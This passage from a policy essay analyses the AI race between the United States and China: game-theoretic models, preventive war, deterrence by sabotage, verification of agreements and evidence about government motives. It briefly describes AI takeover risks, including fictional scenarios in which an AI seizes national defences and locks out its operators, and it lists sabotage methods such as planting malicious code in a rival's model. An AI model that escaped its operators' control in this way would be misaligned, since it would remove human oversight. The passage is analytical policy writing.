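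Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's, because it is more dangerous than its advocates assume and the prize may be smaller. If they are right, a state should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game of trust.

They list five ways AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Three are an AI takeover, the misuse of an obedient AI, and a war to stop a rival. The other two are slower. A series of smaller shocks could make society collapse, or people could gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control of their own institutions. These possibilities rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one still has to consider the others. If each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. In the two-state game, racing alone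 stops being worthwhile once its risk of catastrophe passes 20%.

A race needs a finishing line. People don't talk about a race for GDP, because a country that falls behind can keep growing and may catch up. The same would be true of AI if winning didn't bring a decisive strategic advantage. In the two-state game, suppose the risks stay the same but losing is worth 70 instead of 20. Joining a race is then worth 59.5 and staying out is worth 63, so a state should let its rival race alone. It would still prefer to race if its rival held back. If the prize for winning also falls, from 100 to 85, racing alone is worth only 76.5, and holding back is better whatever the rival does. A reader who doubts that an ultra-AI could overcome nuclear deterrence therefore has a reason to reject racing even if the risk of catastrophe is fairly low.

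A newer RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. It models the United States and China as players whose economies would grow most if they cooperated. In the first version of the game, which they play only once, each still sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come from AI breakthroughs, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

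Surprisingly, repetition makes matters worse. Players who expect to meet again can usually reward cooperation and punish betrayal, and several people in the LessWrong discussion hoped that this would help with AI. Repetition may fail to help because the threat of future punishment deters players less if they might win for good in the next round. Shulman and Armstrong had similarly argued that a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion in breach of a treaty might become strong enough to ignore any penalty.

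Root finds conditions for cooperation only after he adds risks that build up and threaten both states, such as misuse, loss of control, and the spread of dangerous AI to others. The two states could then have reason to work together to limit that spread. Earlier versions of his model leave out these shared risks, so their pessimistic results apply to states that fear each other but not yet the technology.

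Roussel and colleagues put the shared danger at the centre of their model to test the common objection that a moratorium on developing ultra-AI would never be in a state's own interest. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, raised this objection after prominent scientists called for a ban in October 2025. It argued that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and mentioned that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

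In the model, each of two states either pauses, which removes the risk of catastrophe from its own work, or races, which brings a 15% risk. Four other quantities affect the choice:

- how far one state is ahead of the other;
- how much of the benefit goes only to the winner;
- how bad an uncontrolled ultra-AI would be, compared with the value of a safe victory;
- how uncertain the technology is.

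Four results are possible, depending on these quantities. If both states fear an uncontrolled AI enough, both pause. If they fear it less than they fear a rival's victory, both race, and this is most likely when they are almost level. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other. In the fourth result, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and its lead gives it time to, while the follower races because cutting corners is its only chance to overtake.

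According to the newer paper, *Racing to the Precipice* contains the first two results but lacks the others for two reasons. Its teams adjust their safety by degrees, whereas governments in the newer model choose between pausing and racing. The newer model also allows a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with total enmity considers defeat as bad as a catastrophe, so it fears no outcome more than losing.

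A state may need to fear catastrophe far more than it values victory before it has reason not to race. If a state would get nothing by losing but would be sure to come first by racing, with an 85% chance of victory and a 15% chance of catastrophe, it should race unless catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. This threshold is lower when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about the technology also lowers it, because neither side can then be confident that cutting corners would bring it victory.

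The 15% figure is a weak point. Roussel and colleagues base it partly on a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. They also cite an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Neither survey measures how much risk a state adds by racing instead of pausing, and that difference should decide the matter, as it did for Miller's investor. The case for a moratorium would be weaker if a pause left some risk in place, or if racing added less than 15%.

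The lopsided result is the most discouraging for anyone who hopes the leader can set an example. The United States led in 2026, so the model gives China, as the follower, the stronger motive to gamble. Yet Rendall and colleagues saw no sign that China was determined to race to superintelligence. China may not believe in the intelligence explosion, may fear it more than the model assumes, or may think coming second would be bearable. Each possibility would change a number in the model, but an outsider who could see only that China was not racing could not tell which explanation was right.

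Roussel and colleagues accept that there is little room for a moratorium now, but they think the room is growing because people increasingly fear an uncontrolled AI. They cite polls in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. These polls are weaker evidence than they look, because the model uses the payoffs of governments rather than voters, and voters who want to delay superintelligence may also want to be sure that China delays it. A joint pause would be stable only if the leaders of both countries feared uncontrolled AI enough and each had some reason to believe that the other did too.

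## What would a rival do if it saw a seed AI coming?

A state that is losing the race can speed up, accept defeat, or try to stop the leader. If it expects an ultra-AI to leave it permanently at the leader's mercy, it has a reason to attack before the ultra-AI exists, while its own forces still matter. Such an attack would be preventive, meaning that it aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage rather than to answer an attack already under way. Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts since Thucydides have blamed wars on uneven growth in power, and that states have previously gone to war because they feared a rival's coming superiority.

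### A war over a mistaken belief

One reader recommended Miller's *Singularity Rising* for pointing out that an intelligence explosion could endanger humanity merely by seeming possible. If a nuclear power thought, rightly or wrongly, that a hostile country was about to build a rapidly self-improving AI, it might use nuclear weapons to stop the project, even at the risk of a world war.

The speeches in the book's fifth chapter support only part of this. Miller's imaginary president fears a Chinese project he cannot check on, but he orders his generals to hurry, not to attack. A government that shared his reasoning would launch a nuclear strike only if it also thought that it would probably lose the race and that bombs would stop the winner.

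A government might attack a rival's project even if it thought its own defeat was unlikely. Suppose it believes an attack has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war and otherwise a 50% chance of ending the project for good. If it considers war and permanent defeat equally bad, it should attack once it puts the chance of defeat without an attack above roughly 18%. If it considers war three times as bad, the threshold rises to about 55%. If an intelligence explosion is in fact impossible, the government accepts a 10% chance of nuclear war to prevent something that could not have happened.

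Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed country from doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. War might also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

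A frightened state could also make war more likely without attacking anyone. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states that are losing ground might let machines decide when to launch their nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Such a system might make retaliation more certain, but it would leave people less time to notice a false alarm.

### Deterrence by sabotage

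The best-known plan for keeping the peace tries to turn rivals' desire to stop each other into a deterrent. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025 by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Under the plan, if one state tries to gain sole possession of an ultra-AI, its rivals sabotage the project by secretly spoiling its training runs or destroying its data centres. Each state is expected to hold back because it knows the others would do this.

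The plan does not require a rival to decide whether the leader would control its AI, because the rival would be in danger either way, from the leader if it kept control and, along with everyone else, from the AI if it didn't. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine the plan's threat with policies to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists and to stay competitive.

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents the plan as advice to the United States, which it says should warn rivals that a destabilising AI project will provoke retaliation, improve its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and watch foreign projects more closely. But the United States had the leading laboratories in 2026, so if the deterrent is mutual, those laboratories are the first targets. Deterrence would not be mutual if the American government threatened Chinese projects while its own companies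 went as fast as they could.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had an ultra-AI. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months. If both were true, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the whole plan would work as described.

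The same odds imply a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down. That could mean anything from rebuilding the data centres underground to a nuclear exchange. These numbers are guesses by one analyst, who started out as a sceptic and co-wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* with Peter Wildeford in April 2025. They still show that someone can think both that deterrence will probably fail and that sabotage is quite likely.

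The other main critics were David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and three analysts at RAND. Abecassis set out changes that MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. The RAND analysts' paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), reviewed the plan soon after it appeared. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered the critics. The dispute is about whether a rival could see the project, know when to act, stop it, and avoid a war.

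### Could a rival see an explosion?

A leading AI project needs buildings, power lines and chips that a foreign government can find. Delaney also expects China to learn a lot about what happens inside American laboratories, because its spies are skilled and the laboratories have poor security. He thinks a takeoff lasting months or years would give China time to notice and respond. But China might misunderstand what it saw. More influential figures in China than in America seem to doubt that large language models can lead to an ultra-AI, and it is harder to predict a new technology's effects than to follow its progress. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that either side's intelligence on the other would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

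An explosion driven by software alone would be much harder to see, because the laboratory would need no new buildings or chips. From a satellite, a data centre looks the same whether its computers are answering customers' questions or running a million AI researchers. A rival might see indirect signs, such as a company limiting its customers' use or no longer releasing its best models, but a shortage of chips or a fear of hackers would explain these just as well.

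Even people inside the laboratory might be unsure. METR had wide access at Anthropic but could not measure the company's acceleration precisely. A foreign spy would usually know less. A rival that stole a model could learn what the laboratory's AI could do on the day of the theft, but not how fast it was improving. In the fastest version of the earlier illustration, a rival that became certain only after the sixth doubling would have less than two months before the tenth.

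The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the Perry World House collection, thinks most of the danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before human-level AI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge each other. She therefore argues that faster development could make great-power relations more stable. Faster development would shorten the period of doubt, but a government that has to decide within weeks whether its rival is about to dominate it may be more likely to make a mistake than one that has several years.

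### When to act, and how

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, since everybody knows when a nuclear weapon has gone off, but no single event marks the moment when an AI project becomes intolerable. Recursive self-improvement doesn't provide a clear red line, because AI already helps to improve AI and its share of the work rises gradually. Delaney warns that the leader could use "salami-slicing" tactics, making each training run only slightly larger than the last so that its rival never had an obvious occasion to respond.

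He replies that a threat can deter even if nobody knows exactly when the other side would carry it out. NATO countries do not specify what a Russian aircraft must do before they shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never shoot. He adds that a rival could begin with minor sabotage, which would let the leader work out what the rival would tolerate.

The comparison with aircraft is reassuring only up to a point, because a NATO country that waits too long to shoot down a drone can shoot down the next one, while a state that waits too long to stop an intelligence explosion may not get another chance. Uncertainty about the line therefore frightens both the state making the threat and the one receiving it. This is the RAND critics' main worry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr quotes their warning that the two sides would watch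 each other with near-paranoid intensity, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

A rival that decided to act would have many methods to choose from. Delaney lists them roughly in order of severity:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres;
- deniable sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut cables or damage power connections;
- assassinating leading AI researchers;
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid;
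- tactical nuclear strikes on the same targets;
- nuclear explosions high above the country, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics over a huge area.

The milder methods might not be enough. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that AI computing is still very concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage. The leader could protect it by building underground or spreading its training over many sites, but the delay and expense would help the rival catch up. A saboteur could also plant malicious code in a model, or just claim to have done so. If the leader's generals could no longer trust their AI, it would be of little military use.

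Secret sabotage is the method least likely to start a war, but it is a poor deterrent. A laboratory that thinks its training run failed by accident will fix what it thinks went wrong and start again. To deter the leader, the rival has to let the leader know that it was responsible and what would make the sabotage stop, which gives the leader someone to retaliate against.

The leads measured in 2026 were four or five months, so sabotage that delayed the leader by six months would put the saboteur ahead. The former leader would then have the same reason to attack that the saboteur had. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. If China were worried enough to attack, he adds, it might also be willing to limit its own projects in return for an American slowdown. In that case, sabotage would be a way to force negotiations.

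Mazarr notes that if the leading state reached ultra-AI before anyone attacked it, it could prevent the attack. MAIM may therefore give the leader a reason to hide its work and finish quickly, which is the behaviour it is supposed to discourage. Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace depended on both sides being able to retaliate, so that neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to remain ready to strike first.

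To reduce the danger of escalation, Delaney suggests that advocates of MAIM should favour data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people and would not hit military sites. They should also oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can monitor and sabotage a project by hacking has less need for missiles. But the same weaknesses would let the rival steal the model, so a government that sees its lead as its main protection is unlikely to agree to weaker security.

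The objections are strongest against missiles and weakest against hacking. States already hack each other regularly, so some sabotage seems likely if governments come to believe in an intelligence explosion, though it is much less certain that sabotage would deter anyone.

### When would a state attack?

Two other RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), asked more generally when AI might lead to preventive war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop somebody else from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

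Clark (2025) summarises their framework in *Import AI 430*. A government deciding whether to attack would consider how large and how sudden the change in power would be, whether an attack would prevent it, and what it would lose by attacking. It would also consider whether it expects to fight the stronger rival eventually anyway, which would give it more reason to fight early. The risk of attack is greatest when leaders expect human-level AI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think the change will be quick and the first state to build it will stay ahead. These beliefs are close to the second, third and fourth premises of the race argument, so a government that accepts the case for racing has also accepted much of the case for attacking.

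The finding about monopolies suggests that the leader would attack the follower, the reverse of the usual picture of a desperate follower attacking the leader. A leader that already has human-level AI knows what the AI can do, may have new weapons, and may think it can attack without suffering much in return, while a follower would have to attack a stronger opponent over something that does not exist yet. So a state close to building its own seed AI might be in the most danger just after its rival had succeeded. Delaney adds that Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage the leader, because Russia has no other way to compete.

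Much of the research that Burdette and Demelash cite is about nuclear proliferation, where states have faced a similar choice. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The United States also did not go to war to stop the Soviet Union from ending its original nuclear monopoly. This record fits the view that preventive war is unlikely, especially between countries that can do each other great harm. But American leaders could expect to coexist with a nuclear-armed China, whereas leaders who thought that a rival's ultra-AI meant permanent subjugation would have less reason to hold back.

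Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Leaders won't prepare for powerful AI unless they understand how powerful it could become, but understanding this may make them more willing to go to war over it. He still thinks most people would choose to inform them. He reports that the RAND researchers propose making attacks harder by spreading AI development over many well-protected data centres, so that a rival can't stop it by destroying a few.

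### The same belief is a reason to agree

Carl Shulman argued in *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009) that belief in an intelligence explosion strengthens the incentives both to race and to cooperate. The prize for coming first is larger, but so is the loss from coming second, and an accident could ruin both sides. If two equally matched states race, each has at best an even chance of getting everything, and otherwise gets nothing. A guaranteed half share would be worth as much on average, and most governments would prefer it to gambling with their country's existence. If the race also carried a 30% risk of catastrophe, each state's chance of winning would fall to 35%, and the half share would be clearly better.

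States in an ordinary arms race have less to gain from such a bargain, because the loser usually survives and can try again. Shared dangers also made cooperation possible in Root's game.

The hard part is trusting the other side to hand over its half. A promise the United States made before building an ultra-AI might mean little afterwards, when nobody could enforce it. Delaney mentions one possible solution, which is to build the promise into the AI. Its makers could specify that it must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without this rule. The other government would need to verify that the AI had the rule and would obey it, and no laboratory can yet guarantee that it would obey. Delaney also points out that the winner might not want to crush its rival, since it would lose trade and might still risk a few of its cities.

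Rendall and colleagues note that human-level AI could help monitor arms control agreements and give states new ways to make binding commitments. This would help most if human-level AI arrived well before an ultra-AI. In a fast explosion, the two sides might not have time to build such tools and learn to trust them.

### What would inspectors have to find?

An agreement to stop short of an ultra-AI would have to cover computers, what people do with them, and the models themselves. The computers are the easiest to check. Inspectors could guard against the fake programs that Miller's president feared by comparing the chips a country had made or bought with those in its declared data centres, and asking where the rest were.

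Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors would have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work, and a million AIs doing AI research from a million doing customer service, without learning enough to copy the laboratory's secrets. They would have no way to track ideas. A few researchers might find a much better training method with modest computing power, write it on a page, and wait to use it. A cheat could also keep a copy of its best model after promising to delete it.

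How much someone could gain by cheating depends on how far the explosion has gone when the agreement takes effect. The next table uses the ten doublings from the earlier illustration and shows how long a secret project would take to complete the remaining ones. It assumes that the project starts with a copy of the best existing model and that progress is proportional to computing power.

| Doublings completed before the agreement | Full-sized secret project, r = 1.5 | One tenth the size, r = 1.5 | One tenth the size, r = 1 |
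|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 16.5 years | 50 years |
| Three | 7 months | 5.5 years | 35 years |
| Six | 2 months | 19 months | 20 years |

If inspectors needed a year to find a secret project and persuade their governments to act, they could catch every small project in the table, even on the fastest path. They would catch a full-sized one only if the agreement had stopped AI development near the beginning. Limits on secret computing power therefore matter a great deal. An agreement is also much easier to enforce early, but that is when governments will have the least evidence that they need one. A breakthrough in efficiency would shorten all the times in the table.

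If a state secretly broke a treaty, penalties might come too late to stop it, but sabotage such as a cyberattack could delay its project at once. Delaney argues that a MAIM arrangement would need good verification to last for years, because a state that can't tell whether its rivals are complying has a reason to break out first. An agreement might be more stable if both sides reserved sabotage for proven violations instead of leaving each other to guess what would provoke it.

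### Surviving the transition first

RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would rather make attacks useless than threaten them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should prioritise avoiding disaster on the way to human-level AI, whatever course the technology takes. It should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against the new military abilities that AI might give its opponents. Their plan draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and aims to leave American leaders with as many options as possible in a world with advanced AI. It does not try to win the race or slow AI down.

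This plan removes one reason for haste. A state that expects to survive coming second can take more care, and its rival gains less from attacking it. But the defences have to work against weapons that nobody has invented yet. If an ultra-AI could produce such weapons within weeks, a slower country might not have time to respond, so the plan offers the most protection if the explosion is slow. The plan also does little by itself to stop the United States from losing control of its own AI.

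Besides protection, Mazarr would have the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would also watch the other's progress closely, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and strengthen its infrastructure and cyber defences. He calls this "Resilient Equilibrium". He knows that the two governments trust each other too little for pledges to be enough, but thinks the pledges would give later agreements something to build on.

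His proposal depends on his forecast that ultra-AI will emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with discoveries taking years to turn into products and weapons. If so, no single step would let one state dominate the rest, and a preventive attack would have little purpose. He writes that neither government so far seems to expect a sudden moment of defeat. He accepts that this could change, and that what leaders believe matters at least as much as the truth. If they came to expect a fast explosion, a pledge not to attack would require the weaker state to give up its last chance of stopping the stronger one.

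Mazarr and Mueller both helped to write the critique of MAIM, so their proposals and the critique are not independent of each other. The two proposals also raise the same problem as the advice to spread out data centres. Protection makes an attack less tempting, but Mazarr's measures include hiding parts of the AI industry as well as hardening them. A country that hides its computers from missiles also hides them from inspectors, so its rival cannot tell whether it is preparing to survive a race or to win one in secret. Hardened sites whose locations both sides know would avoid some of this problem, as long as each side was confident that the other had declared all its sites.

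## Do governments and armed forces act on this belief?

Governments compete over AI, but little of what they do requires a belief in an intelligence explosion. A state might want AI that finds targets and flies drones, companies that lead a very large industry, or the first seed AI because it expects an explosion to follow. With any of these aims, it would buy chips, build data centres and talk about winning a race.

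### Evidence that would tell the motives apart

| What to look for | Useful military AI | Economic leadership | The first seed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the money goes | Drones, targeting, training for officers | Power stations, chip factories, exports | The largest training runs and automated AI research |
| Sales of advanced chips to the rival | Reluctant | Willing, if they pay | Almost none |
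| Secrecy | Around weapons | Around trade secrets | Around model weights, research methods and staff |
| Treatment of AI companies | Contracts | Light rules, help with permits | Close supervision, merger or seizure |
| View of second place | A disadvantage | A loss of income | Permanent defeat |

Speeches are the weakest evidence, because officials with any of these aims would promise to win. Suppose an observer starts with a 50% chance that a government wants the first seed AI. If 90% of governments that want it would declare that the winner takes everything, and 80% of other governments would too, the declaration raises that chance only to 53%. Chip sales are more informative. If only 10% of governments that want the first seed AI would sell advanced chips to their rival, compared with 60% of the others, a sale lowers the chance from 50% to 14%. These percentages are invented, but they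 show why an action that suits one motive and harms another is better evidence than a slogan that suits every motive.

### American policy

The clearest official call for a race came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). The commission has no power to start such a program, and there is no public sign that Congress has started one. A year later the White House launched the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research. Private companies still build the leading American models.

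The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, predicts that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. All of this could happen without an ultra-AI. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) describe the plan as an outline of short- and medium-term steps, and think that Washington is paying little attention to a comprehensive national strategy. A government that expected an ultra-AI to decide who rules the world would have reason to plan further ahead.

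The defence authorisation act that became law in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study how AGI might arrive, what rivals are doing about it, and how people could keep the power to override it. The committee's report is due by the end of January 2027. Congress evidently considers AGI possible, but it asked for a study rather than a crash programme. The Pentagon's more visible plans concern weapons. On 30 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd's Epoch Times story *Bessent* (2026).

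The Trump administration has mostly left AI companies alone. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes a White House framework from March 2026 that asked Congress to stop state laws from getting in the way of "global AI dominance" and not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. In May Trump postponed an order on voluntary checks, saying that America was leading China and that he didn't want to interfere with that. In June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful new models for government review 30 days before release.

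Light regulation fits all three motives, since a government might believe that private companies will build an ultra-AI fastest if left alone. The government's testing budget is better evidence of what it believes. CAISI, its centre for testing AI, receives $10 million, which Ferguson reckons is less than a top laboratory pays a senior researcher. If officials thought one of these laboratories was about to build a machine that could defeat every other state, they would probably spend more to find out how close it was.

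American chip policy also fits the race argument badly. The United States restricts which chips China can buy, but Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened the rules, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips there under certain conditions. A state racing for the first seed AI should be very unwilling to sell its rival the computing power needed for automated research. Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That strategy is reasonable for a contest lasting decades but poor for one that could end in a few years.

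Officials' statements are much closer to the race argument. In September, Rendall and colleagues report, Trump proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In November, according to Frudd, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", but in American government usage this no longer means an ultra-AI, and it now includes even an AI that sorts an agency's letters. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), Trump signed an executive order on 29 September that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents. The new wording of his slogan is therefore no evidence that he has come to expect an intelligence explosion.

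The same is true of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other members as the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force has 120 days, until about early February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it will not be an AI research laboratory. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which built reactors and bombs, it will write a report and coordinate other agencies.

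Clayton's own reasoning is closer to the race argument. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." He added that being first would put the United States in a better position to deal with AI's dangers, which resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a large lead. But Clayton did not say what the country had to be first to build. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that America must stay ahead because attackers were using dangerous Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. His argument is about hacking and would hold even if AI could never improve itself.

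The US government's actions suggest that it wants economic leadership and better weapons more than the first seed AI. Officials may hold different views, though, and those who expect an intelligence explosion might be unable to change policy. The country could also be racing towards a seed AI without the government having decided to. A Chinese analyst who saw OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by 2028, Trump's slogans and an intelligence chief in charge of a Super Intelligence Force might reasonably conclude that the race was national policy.

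### A defence writer's case for winning

The full race argument appears in military writing. Ben Zweibelson, who directs the Strategic Innovation Group at U.S. Space Command, wrote *Strong Artificial Intelligence* in a personal capacity. He expects AGI within about a decade and thinks an ultra-AI able to run a whole society could follow in less than a year. In his view, the first nation to reach that point might immediately gain a military advantage that no existing weapons could deter, and its rivals could never regain parity. He wants Western democracies to guard their AI secrets, restrict chip exports and impose sanctions so that China and Russia reach it later or not at all.

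Zweibelson thinks a lead of three to six months might be too short, while one or two years could allow time to reduce the risks. The leads measured in 2026, of four or five months, fall within the range he thinks might be too short. He also warns that a state about to lose the race might consider a nuclear first strike.

Zweibelson accepts most of the premises of the race argument but doubts that the winner would remain in control. He thinks human operators could not detect an ultra-AI that had turned against them. The article contains two fictional scenarios, and both end in disaster. In one, an American AI takes over the country's defences on 27 May 2030. A Chinese AI responds within twelve hours, and the two destroy so much technology that people return to seventeenth-century conditions without knowing which side won. In the other, the leaders of 27 countries promise that people will control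 a new AI defence network, and a week later its operators are locked out. These scenarios give stronger reasons not to build the machine than to build it first, but Zweibelson still wants the "Free World" to win because he fears that an authoritarian winner would use AGI to obliterate all opposition.

Zweibelson's article suggests that most armed forces disagree with him, though one article cannot show what they believe. He complains that military theorists usually treat AI as another new weapon, which changes how people fight but not the nature of war. He relies heavily on civilians such as Nick Bostrom, Aschenbrenner and Eliezer Yudkowsky for his account of AGI. The argument seems to have reached military readers from people who write about AI, rather than from military planners.

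### What China seems to want

American advocates of racing say that China will build an ultra-AI if the United States doesn't. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They think some of these people believe the story and others may be exaggerating the threat, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Ferguson gives the example of Leading the Future, a political action committee that argues AI rules would help China gain superiority. It has support from an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and it raised more than $125 million in a year.

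The source of a story doesn't settle whether it is true, and Chinese officials would not talk about a secret project if Beijing had one. China's actions are better evidence, and many of them aim to spread ordinary AI. In August 2025 its government published the "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Chinese companies also give away the weights of many of their best models. A government that expected such a model to bring it world power would be unlikely to allow this. But a follower gains more from openness than a leader does, and Beijing could stop the releases if Chinese models took the lead.

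Other evidence suggests greater ambition. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his company's goal is AGI, and the head of Alibaba has announced a plan for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. China's armed forces also want AI, though apparently for more familiar reasons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says they hope to make decisions faster than their adversaries (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

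*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, considers four possible interpretations of China's policy and finds some truth in each, calling the result a "messy and still-developing mix". AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never become one. This account fits the evidence better than either a determined Chinese race to AGI or complete indifference, but it makes planning difficult for the United States because a country with mixed aims could change course quickly.

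CNAS also rejects the idea that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because its owner might find no workable or affordable way to turn it into power. AGI could even weaken its owner if people lost control of it or it upset the country's politics.

The recommendations reflect this uncertainty. CNAS wants the United States to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also wants diplomatic channels with China, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. Stealing it would help only if the United States still had time to recover, so CNAS is assuming that coming second might be bearable, though the exercise on stopping China allows that it might not be. CNAS adds that AGI may arrive without a clear moment that outsiders could observe, in which case the United States might not know which plan to use.

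### Calls to slow down, and talks with Beijing

In 2026 some of the most prominent calls for restraint came from the leading AI companies. In September, soon after OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the pace needed control. In November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the plan for deterrence by sabotage and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published his own warning. VOA reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

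Companies can have selfish reasons to call for restraint, because rules may burden smaller competitors more and warnings can make a product sound impressive. But a slowdown would cost the leading companies a great deal of revenue, so their calls for restraint shouldn't be dismissed as advertising. These calls also weaken the claim that advocates of racing speak for the people who would have to race.

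The US government did not agree to slow down. Khaleej Times reports that Trump resisted tighter regulation because he thought it could give Chinese firms an advantage. At the end of September, technology executives signed a White House accord on policing themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. In November, Frudd reports, he told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". That objection is about money, and a president who expected an ultra-AI to decide who rules the world would have had a much stronger one. Some members of Congress want much stricter limits. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

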